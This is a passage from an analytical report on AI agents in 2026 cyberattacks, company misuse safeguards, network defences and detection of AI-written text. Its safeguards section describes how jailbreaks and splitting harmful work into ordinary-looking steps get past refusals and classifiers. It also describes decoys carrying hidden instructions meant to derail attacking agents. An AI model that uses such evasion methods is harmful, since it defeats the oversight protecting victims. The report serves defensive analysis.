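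Officials disagree with some researchers about how much skill the software requires. The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks, and the Italian agency takes a similar view of the frameworks it has seen. Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that criminals are still working out how to run the software. On Russian-language forums, some ask for tutors or offer to work for free in order to learn. Both views could be right if the software replaces hacking skill but still takes some skill to set up. Gray expects services that run the software for paying customers, which would remove much of the need for setup skill.

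### When the rise began

The official statements are not fully consistent. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September.

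The simplest explanation is delay. Horne was launching a review that covers the year ending on 31 August and includes a chapter by the NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). The chapter treats greater speed, scale and efficiency as highly likely, so it may reflect evidence from before the attacks took off. Victims also need time to investigate an attack and decide to talk about it. The European Commission took four weeks to confirm the attack on it.

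Alternatively, attackers may have changed their tools without launching many more attacks. AI-assisted attacks would then rise while total exploitation stayed about the same. This distinction is crucial for judging uplift. If a gang that used to break into ten companies a month by hand now breaks into ten with agents, the monthly count of AI-assisted attacks rises from zero to ten, but the number of victims doesn't change.

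The best available evidence on total breaches comes from firms that help organisations recover from attacks. According to Greig, they told Reuters at the end of November that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Even if agents caused the entire increase, the additional breaches would make up 23% (30 of 130) to 50% (100 of 200) of the new total. The share caused by agents could be lower, because breaches might have grown without them. The firms' customers also aren't a random sample of victims. Still, a rise of this size makes it unlikely that attackers are only using agents for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

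### Warnings without numbers

Governments have released very few figures. CISA said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving agent frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and in critical infrastructure. A spokesperson refused to say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. Switzerland confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped with the intrusion. They affected organisations in at least two sectors, but Otto gives no count for those either.

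On 5 December, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It covers ARTEX and similar software, and describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" here means AI. The Trump administration has ordered agencies to use the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI didn't identify the agencies attacked or the attackers, and announced no arrests.

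In its November alert, the FBI traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August. Its December alert covered more tools and sectors, and dated those wider campaigns to at least October. The later date doesn't mean that the attacks paused or restarted, because the two alerts differ in scope and the activity in both may have started earlier than the FBI knows.

Without the total number of agent-run attacks, nobody can calculate how often they succeed. The warnings are compatible with ten successes in a thousand attacks or ten in twenty, which would be very different threats. Agencies may have good reasons for keeping victims' names secret, but they could publish the number of cases, the share in which attackers got in and how long intrusions took. These figures would be far more useful for measuring uplift than another description of how fast the attacks are.

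### Why attribution to AI is uncertain

Investigators usually see what an attacker did to a network, not the model or person that chose the action. The FBI lists several signs of an agent, including very quick decisions, altered versions of failed requests sent almost immediately, and quick use of newly discovered login details. But ordinary scripts can also act quickly, and a skilled human with good software may produce some of the same patterns. Agent frameworks also resemble one another. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in an attacker's files or web traffic, but attackers can change such labels.

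Even when investigators are sure which software was used in an attack, they can't tell from that alone who used it or whether the aim was espionage or money. Microsoft has reported that prominent Chinese state-backed groups use ARTEX, while the FBI describes both criminal and state users.

The claim that AI was involved may also come from someone other than the victim or investigator. In the Commission's case, a spokesman called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but didn't name the software. Politico reported that the EU's computer emergency team had identified ARTEX. The identification may well be correct, but the Commission has published no evidence that outsiders could use to check it or to learn which stages the agents carried out.

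People can also easily make the mistake of blaming AI agents for a breach just because it happened in the same autumn as breaches linked to them. Greig lists recent breaches at five US government departments, the FBI and the CIA alongside CISA's advisory. Otto reports that the breaches at the CIA and the Treasury had been linked to agent frameworks. According to Skinner, officials attributed most of the recent disruptions to US computer systems to technical faults rather than attacks, though the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident.

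People who report on a cyberattack may have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. A victim may find it less embarrassing to blame a new kind of AI attack than to admit leaving a password unchanged, and security firms can sell protection against a new threat. Companies that make AI models might prefer to play down their products' role. These incentives are a reason to give more weight to reports that include evidence outsiders can examine, though they don't mean that any particular report is wrong.

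Unlike investigators, AI companies can see the conversation between the attacker and the model. That is why Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's division of labour in such detail. But most of the attackers using ARTEX have chosen other companies' models, so Anthropic's records may cover a shrinking share of attacks.

The known cases could exaggerate or understate the role of agents. Poorly hidden attacks attract attention, so investigators may find agents more often than they find careful human hackers. But someone who asks a chatbot to write a malicious program and then runs it by hand may leave no sign of AI on the victim's network.

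## How do AI companies limit misuse of their models, and how well does it work?

An AI company can stop some attacks before they reach a victim, because every request to a model on its service passes through its computers. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also run software that checks requests and answers, ban dangerous users, and give verified security professionals wider access. In published tests, the newest safeguards stop most openly harmful requests. They work less well when a harmful job is split into ordinary-looking steps, and they have no effect on models that attackers run themselves.

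Hacking misuse is hard to limit because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Both look for flaws in software, and a defender may have to write a working attack to show that a flaw matters. OpenAI acknowledged in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system could be guaranteed to prevent all misuse without severely harming defensive work, so it uses several layers of safeguards.

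### Training models to refuse

AI companies train their models to refuse requests that company policy forbids. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, so these figures are for unusually hard cases.

An attacker whose request fails can try again. If a model refuses each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

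1 − rⁿ

If attempts were independent, the chance of getting at least one forbidden answer in ten attempts would be 59% with Astra's refusal rate and over 99% with Sol's. Real attempts aren't independent, and one forbidden answer rarely completes an attack, but refusals alone are still weak protection against a persistent person. Newer models don't always refuse more reliably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted those models' refusal boundaries after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

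A model can judge a request only by what it has been told, and the same request can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. For example, administrators routinely list the machines on a network, and attackers do the same early in an attack. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave ten models from mid-2025 eight beginner-level attack tasks divided into steps. The models rarely refused a step, even though they recognised the safety problem in a separate evaluation.

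Che and colleagues also studied 38 novices. Those with code from a model got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared results task by task, also found a benefit, but it wasn't statistically significant. The code therefore probably helped, but modestly. OpenAI has since trained its models on simulated agent tasks in which they must act safely as well as answer safely, so newer models may refuse more of these steps. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still lists harmful work made up of individually permissible steps as a threat to guard against.

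### Checking requests and answers

OpenAI checks for misuse of Astra in two stages. First, a fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checks whether a conversation concerns hacking or biological and chemical risks. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its policies, decides what kind of risk the answer poses and blocks it if the risk is high. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic also blocks some requests in real time on its most capable models, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk.

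A classifier can catch a harmful answer when the model fails to refuse. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. But a classifier that checks one conversation at a time can't detect a plan spread over several. OpenAI has responded by giving its monitoring systems more context for users it already considers high-risk, but this doesn't help with users it hasn't yet identified as high-risk.

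Stricter blocking also stops more legitimate work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured this trade-off with a set of biology questions, and OpenAI published the results:

| Result with safeguards on | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra's safeguards caught more of the harmful requests but wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful (an invented figure), then out of 100,000 requests the safeguards would stop 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 4,700 harmless ones. They would stop about 57 harmless requests for each harmful one. The true ratio should be lower if SecureBio's harmless questions looked more like harmful ones than everyday questions do. But when misuse is rare, even a small error rate means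 that most of the requests a filter stops are harmless.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Some classifiers, called probes, look for patterns in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, instead of reading the text. OpenAI calls them activation classifiers. If a pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the system stops sending the answer to the user while another check examines it, then either resumes or ends the answer. OpenAI has to train new probes for each model because the patterns differ. Anthropic also uses probes, and widened what they look for after studying the 832 accounts it had banned.

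A probe that reads the model's internal activity can act before the user has read the answer, but it doesn't give the company information that the model lacks. If nothing in the conversation hints that an ordinary step has a harmful purpose, the model's internal activity may look the same as it does during honest work.

### Investigating and banning accounts

Account review is the best layer for spotting a harmful job made of steps that each look ordinary, because an investigator can look at everything an account has done over weeks. At OpenAI, repeated attempts to link several exploits or to search for flaws on a large scale can lead to an automated review and sometimes a human one. The company may then monitor the account more closely, limit what it can do, or ban it. Astra has a stricter setting for high-risk accounts, in which it refuses most work that could serve either attack or defence.

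Agents make some of this easier. The company can only guess what a chat user did with an answer, but an agent's results go back to the model, so the company may have a record of the attack itself. That record can be hard to interpret, because Guru and colleagues found that a list of techniques doesn't reliably identify the most dangerous users. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect long autonomous operations as well as individual techniques.

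Bans often come late. Anthropic stopped the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 only after it had broken into several organisations. Users can also open new accounts, and the Bangladeshi propagandist described earlier had 29. A security researcher who is banned by mistake loses a tool for all their work. OpenAI calls bans and other account restrictions "a coarse tool" in a field where the same work can protect or harm.

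### Verifying security professionals

Companies can make safeguards less of a hindrance to defenders by verifying defenders' identities. OpenAI began a programme for this in February 2026, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. By April, it was focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who used the most sensitive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to the programme.

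In August, OpenAI set up two levels of access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research, including developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Applicants verify their identity and make legal declarations about how they will use the models, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in.

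OpenAI measured how often its models completed different kinds of security work at each level. The figures for Astra come from its system card, and the others come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Type of work | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that a flaw can be exploited (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.4% | 92% | – |
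| Simulated attacks (GPT-6 Astra) | 7.4% | 76.9% | – |
| Advanced attack techniques (GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red) | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

The columns differ mostly in permission rather than ability, although GPT-5.6-Cyber also had specialised training. An honest defender who hasn't been verified can hardly use Astra to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Verification can help a defender a great deal. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI published this as a customer's endorsement, so it is weak evidence of how much users typically gain.

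The same figures show how valuable a stolen Red account would be. An identity check establishes who applied for access, but not who is using the account now or whether the target's owner agreed to a test. OpenAI lists hijacked accounts and work outside the approved scope as threats, and keeps some monitoring and blocks in place for verified users.

### Two staged releases

A company can also restrict access to a whole model at first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic also wanted to study the model's hacking abilities and design safeguards before a public release. The selected organisations had a head start of roughly two months before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class,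 for general use on 9 June. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its risk scale. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It released the model on 3 September but limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported it would.

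On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find flaws and help fix them within limits the researcher sets (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*). OpenAI first gave it to a few Daybreak Red customers and planned to release it to the rest over the following weeks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the web browser Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs many servers. The 948 Linux exploits were more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

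These numbers are a good argument for restricting the model, since a criminal could have used the same discoveries. But OpenAI's restriction works differently from the first stage of Glasswing. Later in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public and rated it and GPT-6.2 Sol its most capable models for cybersecurity tasks. It therefore relied mainly on refusals, classifiers and bans to keep attackers from using those abilities. In April and May, Anthropic didn't need safeguards against public misuse of Mythos Preview, because the public had no access to it.

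The head start also does little good if nobody fixes the flaws. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that large companies depend on open-source software whose independent maintainers don't have corporate security budgets. Security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks got early access to GPT-6 Cyber, but a volunteer who maintains a small program those companies rely on might get only more and more bug reports.

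### Why propaganda is harder to block

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned political campaigning, lobbying, election interference, deceit and impersonation. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 allowed more political work but prohibited deceptive or disruptive interference in democratic processes and the targeting of voters. OpenAI's broader ban also covers many honest uses, such as a volunteer writing a campaign leaflet. Anthropic's narrower rule allows these, but applying it often depends on whether the user intends to deceive, which may not be clear from the text.

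A reviewer can at least examine what malware does. Code that locks a user's files and displays a ransom note is suspicious whoever wrote it, although many other hacking tools have honest uses. But a tweet praising a president reads the same whether it comes from a supporter or from someone running 50 fake accounts. In the Kenyan campaign, the tweets were deceptive because of who posted them, and the posting happened on another company's platform.

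Much propaganda consists of opinions or of true stories told with a slant, so checking facts wouldn't catch it. Wrongly blocking political speech also does a different kind of harm from wrongly blocking code. A filter that blocked harsh criticism of a government would silence many real critics and only inconvenience the few people posing as critics.

Companies therefore have to look for signs of an organised operation, such as requests for many personas or instructions that mention fake accounts. ChatGPT refused to plan the smear campaign against Japan's Sanae Takaichi, but the purpose of that request was explicit. Nobody can calculate what share of propaganda attempts is blocked, because the companies' reports count only the operations they caught.

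### What the companies can't control

None of these layers protects an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, because the developer never sees the requests and users can often train the refusals away. Most attackers using ARTEX chose Chinese models, perhaps more for the price than to avoid safeguards, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards did not apply to those attacks.

When a reseller buys access to a model and passes it on, the AI company knows the reseller but not the people who write the prompts. The reseller's account also mixes many customers' unrelated work, which makes patterns of misuse harder to recognise. OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier to each end user so that it can restrict one person without cutting off everyone else. This works only if the business is honest about who its users are, and a reseller who serves criminals has a strong reason to lie.

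Attackers can also switch companies, since a ban at one doesn't automatically apply at another. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that misuse might be possible with any leading company's model, and it works with competitors through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to agree on threats and good practice. Sharing information about users can help too. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign.

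The value of a safeguard therefore depends on the attacker's alternatives:

benefit = attacker's result without the safeguard − attacker's result with the best option left

A bad actor blocked by a safeguard may still be able to use an open-weight model, another company's service, or the same model after many more attempts. If the best of these options works nearly as well, even a perfect safeguard achieves little.

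### Do safeguards mainly burden attackers or defenders?

Safeguards can be worthwhile even if they can be broken. OpenAI thinks some jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used computing power equivalent to about 200,000 hours, or 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The search found new ways to get help with exploits, which OpenAI then acted to block. OpenAI's searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so an outsider would have found the search harder.

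Four private firms that tested Astra for OpenAI found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but outside testers have got past such safeguards on leading companies' models. Safeguards can still help when it's possible to bypass them, because a beginner who has to keep asking may give up. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI were refused at least once. A delay of a few months also gives defenders time to fix flaws before open-weight models catch up with the leading ones, which they have recently trailed by four to seven months.

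Critics can object that safeguards hinder defenders every day while attackers just use other tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that its checks, which also look for unauthorised actions by the model itself, might interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Verification helps large firms first, and O'Shei's volunteer maintainers may not have the time or the paperwork to apply.

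Both sides have a point, because the value of safeguards depends on the target. The autumn's attacks in Britain exploited known weaknesses, and a cheap open model may be good enough for that. Blocking such work on Claude or ChatGPT probably hinders defenders more than criminals. But open models are much worse at attacking well-protected networks. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest range every time, while the open-weight models AISI tested were still getting stuck on an easier one. Safeguards on the best models could therefore prevent far more harm to well-protected networks, at least until open models improve.

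This is a reason to let ordinary users find and fix flaws in their own code, but to allow long chains of attack only for people the company has verified. Daybreak already divides access roughly this way, but unverified defenders can do little once a flaw needs testing, as the 2.4% completion rate shows. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it planned to offer free scanning to selected non-commercial open-source projects, which would reach some of the maintainers Daybreak leaves out.

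## How can organisations defend their networks against agent-run attacks?

Organisations can stop most agent-run attacks with measures that security staff recommended long before LLMs existed. In November 2026, the UK's NCSC wrote that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, as Martin reports. The measures still work because agents mostly get in through mistakes that are easy to correct once noticed. But agents now find those mistakes in minutes, so organisations have much less time to correct them.

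### What the agents exploit

The weaknesses that Faisal lists behind the British incidents include passwords and keys that programmers left in shared code by mistake, errors in configuration files, default or missing passwords, and badly protected APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes a similar case. Attackers used ARTEX, the free agent software, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for the secret keys of OAuth applications, which are programs that an organisation has authorised to act on its systems. With such a key, the agents could log in as the program and use its permissions.

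No software update would have prevented this, because the login worked as designed. *Кібератаки, проведені штучним інтелектом, викрили роки слабкої турботи про кібербезпеку* (Сизов, 2026) relays a similar point from the NCSC, that the agents in the British incidents exploited neglected weaknesses that had often built up over years, rather than new software flaws or known flaws that the victims had failed to patch. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. An organisation that responded to that forecast only by installing every update on time could still have been broken into this autumn because of one forgotten key.

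Prompt updates help defend against other attacks. Martin reports that, according to the NCSC's annual review, even state-linked hackers often used flaws for which victims had been slow to install available fixes.

Preventing any one of these break-ins is easier than preventing all of them. Suppose a large network has 100 forgotten weaknesses, each on a different system, and the organisation fixes 95. If a human attacker has time to check only a random 5% of the systems, the clean-up cuts their chance of finding at least one weakness from 99% to 23%. An agent that checks every system finds all five that remain. A partial clean-up therefore protects much better against a hurried human than against an agent, so organisations also need measures that limit the damage after a break-in.

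### Which stage each measure interrupts

Faisal reports that in November the NCSC advised organisations to fix known weaknesses, correct faulty settings (particularly for identity and access), limit the rate of requests and watch for signs of automation. In December the NCSC warned that the latest models change the risks for all organisations, especially those that don't meet the Cyber Essentials standard. That standard requires firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control of user access and protection against malware.

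These measures act at different points in the attack chain:

| Measure | Stage it interrupts | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Reconnaissance, delivery | The agent can reach fewer systems from the internet |
| Removing and cancelling leaked keys | Reconnaissance, exploitation | The agent finds no key, or one that no longer works |
| Changing default passwords and requiring a login for every API | Exploitation | Easy guesses fail |
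| Prompt updates | Exploitation | Known flaws disappear |
| Malware protection | Installation | Malicious software can't secure a foothold |
| Narrow permissions | Lateral movement, actions on objectives | A stolen account opens few other systems |
| Rate limits | Reconnaissance, exploitation, actions on objectives | Searching, guessing and copying data take longer |

Cancelling a leaked key matters more than deleting it from the code, because old versions may still contain it and an agent may already have copied it.

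Rate limits slow an agent down. At five guesses per second, an agent would need about 33 minutes to try a list of 10,000 common passwords on an account. A limit of five guesses per minute would stretch this to about 33 hours, which gives defenders more than a day to notice. Rate limits don't stop an agent with a leaked key that works on the first try.

Narrow permissions make it harder for an attacking agent to move between systems, which many models have struggled to do. Chee (2026), in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, reports that the security firm Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten leading models. All ten broke into the test system, which Ensign called a trivial task, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. Ensign published these results in August, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since crossed a better-protected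 network in every attempt, so organisations shouldn't rely on this weakness lasting. But even a very capable agent has more work to do if the first account it captures can access almost nothing.

Agents may also change which flaws an organisation should fix first. Security teams usually start with the most serious ones. Siddharth Deshpande of the security firm Palo Alto Networks told Chee that agents can combine several minor flaws into a major attack, so teams can no longer safely ignore a long list of minor flaws.

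### Noisy attacks and decoys

Current agent attacks are noisy, so the NCSC advises defenders to look for rapid retries and unusual volumes of requests. The agency warns that future frameworks may prioritise stealth. This would probably make attacks less effective, because much of the noise comes from the exhaustive searching that helps agents succeed.

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it in time. A company that reviews its alerts every morning could find that an overnight attack has already succeeded. The benefit of detection is roughly

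share of attacks stopped = share detected in time × share of those that the response contains

If defenders detect 80% of attacks early enough but contain only half of those, they stop 40%.

Decoys can make alerts more reliable. A defender plants a fake file, login or server (often called a canary or a honeypot) that no employee has any reason to use, so almost any use of it is suspicious. Ordinary monitoring has to separate an attacker's traffic from that of real users.

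Three recent tests suggest that agents often fall for decoys:

| Test | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon3 | 21 AI models, compared with human hackers | Models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, humans 37% |
| Tracebit | 59 runs of ARTEX on Amazon's cloud service | Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes |
| Agent-Trap | Attacks with and without decoys beside the real weakness | Attack success fell from 95.8% to 79.2% |

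Chee reports the Horizon3 figures. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, attributes them to the models' training. He says the models learn from public security data to open things like files of login details, but that this data doesn't include the internal information that could give a decoy away. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports the cloud experiment. If the 59 runs were independent, they would be good evidence that ARTEX touches a decoy at least 95% of the time in that setting. But Tracebit sells decoys and chose the setting, so the rate in a customer's network could be lower.

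In the Agent-Trap test, which *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites from Wang and colleagues, about four in five attacks still succeeded. This result is the most sobering because the first two tests measured only whether the attacker touched a decoy, not whether the attack succeeded. The evidence doesn't support Antani's claim that well-placed deception, combined with a process for containing attacks, can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". He adds that a capable attacker may recognise the deception and that organisations need other controls too. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* also cites research in which some agents were good at spotting honeypots.

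A decoy is better at revealing an intruder than at revealing whether the intruder is an AI. If half of all intruders were agents and Horizon3's rates applied to both kinds, the chance that an intruder who touched a decoy was an agent would be

0.785 ÷ (0.785 + 0.37) ≈ 68%

That would be weak evidence that AI carried out an attack, but the defender's immediate response would be much the same either way.

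Researchers are now trying to make decoys trigger an automatic response. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested fake assets and a fake credential whose alerts led to action against one particular client, and measured the effect on a legitimate client using the same system. This effect matters because cutting off a real customer by mistake causes some of the harm the company was trying to prevent. The study also included a control with the same protection but no decoys, which its literature review describes as uncommon. Without such a control, decoys can get credit for stopping attacks that the rest of the protection would have stopped anyway.

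Two designs are more ambitious and try to interfere with the agent. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* proposes luring the agent into an isolated copy of the system, where its actions can't affect the original. Mantis, a system by Pasquini and colleagues, plants hidden instructions in decoys to derail the attacking model or turn the attack against its operator. *Optional Traps* avoids such instructions so that its defence doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to them.

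### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to search their own systems for flaws. Martin reports that the British government began one such effort, Project DROMOS, as a four-week pilot, then extended it to live government systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities". People still have to confirm each finding and decide what to fix, so the number of confirmed and repaired flaws would be a better measure of the project's value than this count.

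The government has also set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents that will focus at first on detecting and blocking attacks. Private security firms and open-source programmers will write the agents, and the NCSC will supply the platform for them and information about threats. According to Futurescot, the NCSC eventually wants "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend systems in real time.

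Software makers are already fixing flaws at a record rate. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that major companies were fixing hundreds in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. These totals don't measure how much safer defenders are, because a thousand fixes could remove most of a program's serious flaws or only a small part of them.

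A fix also protects nobody until users install it. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their technology as AI uncovers old flaws. One update can contain many fixes, which reduces the number of installations, but companies often test updates first to make sure they don't break anything. Some companies run equipment so old that its maker has stopped issuing updates. Horne criticised organisations for keeping such systems to save money.

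Attackers can also learn where to look from a published fix or warning. On 21 October, security firms disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, that they had found with AI's help. Chee reports that the web security company Cloudflare then saw hacking attempts rise into the millions. It isn't clear whether those attackers used AI. But if agents shorten the time attackers need, companies that install fixes at the same pace will be exposed for longer. A company that takes 14 days to install a fix is exposed for four days if attackers need ten days to develop an attack, and for 13 days if they need one. Using AI to find flaws helps that company in the long run but can increase its risk over the next two weeks.

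### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use autonomous AI more freely than defenders can. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Martin (2026) adds in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because an exploit works or malicious software contacts its operator. A defender's agent often has no such signal, since a quiet network might be secure or might contain an intruder nobody has noticed.

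Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker who fails can usually try again, but a defensive agent works on systems that the organisation needs, and a bad update or firewall rule could shut them down. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence down.

He recommends judging each automated task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Summarising threat reports for an analyst is low-risk, because a bad summary changes nothing on the network. Temporarily locking one employee's account has little reach and is easy to undo. Rewriting a hospital's firewall rules could affect every department at once, so a person should approve it. This suggests that organisations can automate some of the fast responses needed against agent-run attacks without giving an agent control of the whole network.

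The NCSC's annual review predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they can monitor their environment, change it and decide what behaviour is acceptable in it. Defenders can also give an AI model their code and network plans, which an outside attacker usually has to discover or steal. Fixing a flaw also removes it for every attacker.

The two positions differ mostly in time frame. Chismon was describing today's defensive agents, and thinks the problem of making them safe enough to act alone is still unsolved. The review says defenders will realise their advantage only with clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* similarly says that attackers will gain in the near term and that defences may improve later.

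For the near term, the evidence favours Chismon. In the autumn's incidents, attackers used agents against real organisations. Palo Alto Networks described an attacker with frontier AI breaching a company's network in under ten hours, and estimated that several people would have needed about two weeks without AI. If they worked around the clock, AI made the attack more than 30 times as fast, but this is one security firm's estimate for one case. In late November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. This weakened an argument that defenders could make earlier, that record patching had not coincided with a comparable rise in attacks.

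There is less direct evidence that AI will favour defenders in the long term. DROMOS, the year's patches and the flaws that companies found through Anthropic's Project Glasswing show that AI can find many weaknesses before criminals use them. To show that defenders are winning, researchers would have to compare break-ins at organisations that use AI in this way with break-ins at similar organisations that don't. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

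The answer may also differ between organisations. A large software company can search its own code, fix what it finds and pay people to supervise defensive agents. A dentist's office buys its software from others and may have no security staff, so it benefits from AI-assisted patching mainly through automatic updates. Those updates won't remove a default password or cancel a leaked key. If large companies become harder to attack while agents reduce the work of attacking small organisations, many criminals will have good reason to turn to the small ones. Chismon advises both to keep improving security in the traditional way and not to wait for defensive agents to protect them.

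## How can platforms and governments counter automated influence campaigns?

False alarms are a central problem in defending against automated influence campaigns. A platform that bans the wrong account may silence someone during an election, whereas an employee wrongly locked out by a company's security software can call the help desk. Platforms also have to judge millions of strangers whose posts look unremarkable individually. In published tests, detectors do well against campaigns that don't try to hide and much worse against careful ones. Researchers have hardly tested some other defences, such as requiring proof that an account belongs to a person.

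### Detecting AI-written text

Commercial detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI writing, but they can miss much of the text that AI has written. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the detector Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. It labelled 26.5% of LLM-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences as fully human. The miss rate depended strongly on which version of an LLM rewrote the abstract.

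*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports better results. Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and caught everything that three recent models had generated. Zero errors in 200 texts is still compatible with wrongly flagging about 1.5% of human texts. Rewritten text may also be harder to detect because more of the human original survives. If so, platforms would have more trouble detecting text like that of DCWeekly and the French agency LKM, which both used AI to rewrite existing news stories.

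AI-text detectors don't always agree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-written and 500 it had labeled human-written. GPTZero gave a different label to 118 of them, and 108 of those were articles that Pangram had labeled AI-written. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks Pangram first of seven detectors, with an overall score of 0.982 against 0.909 for GPTZero.

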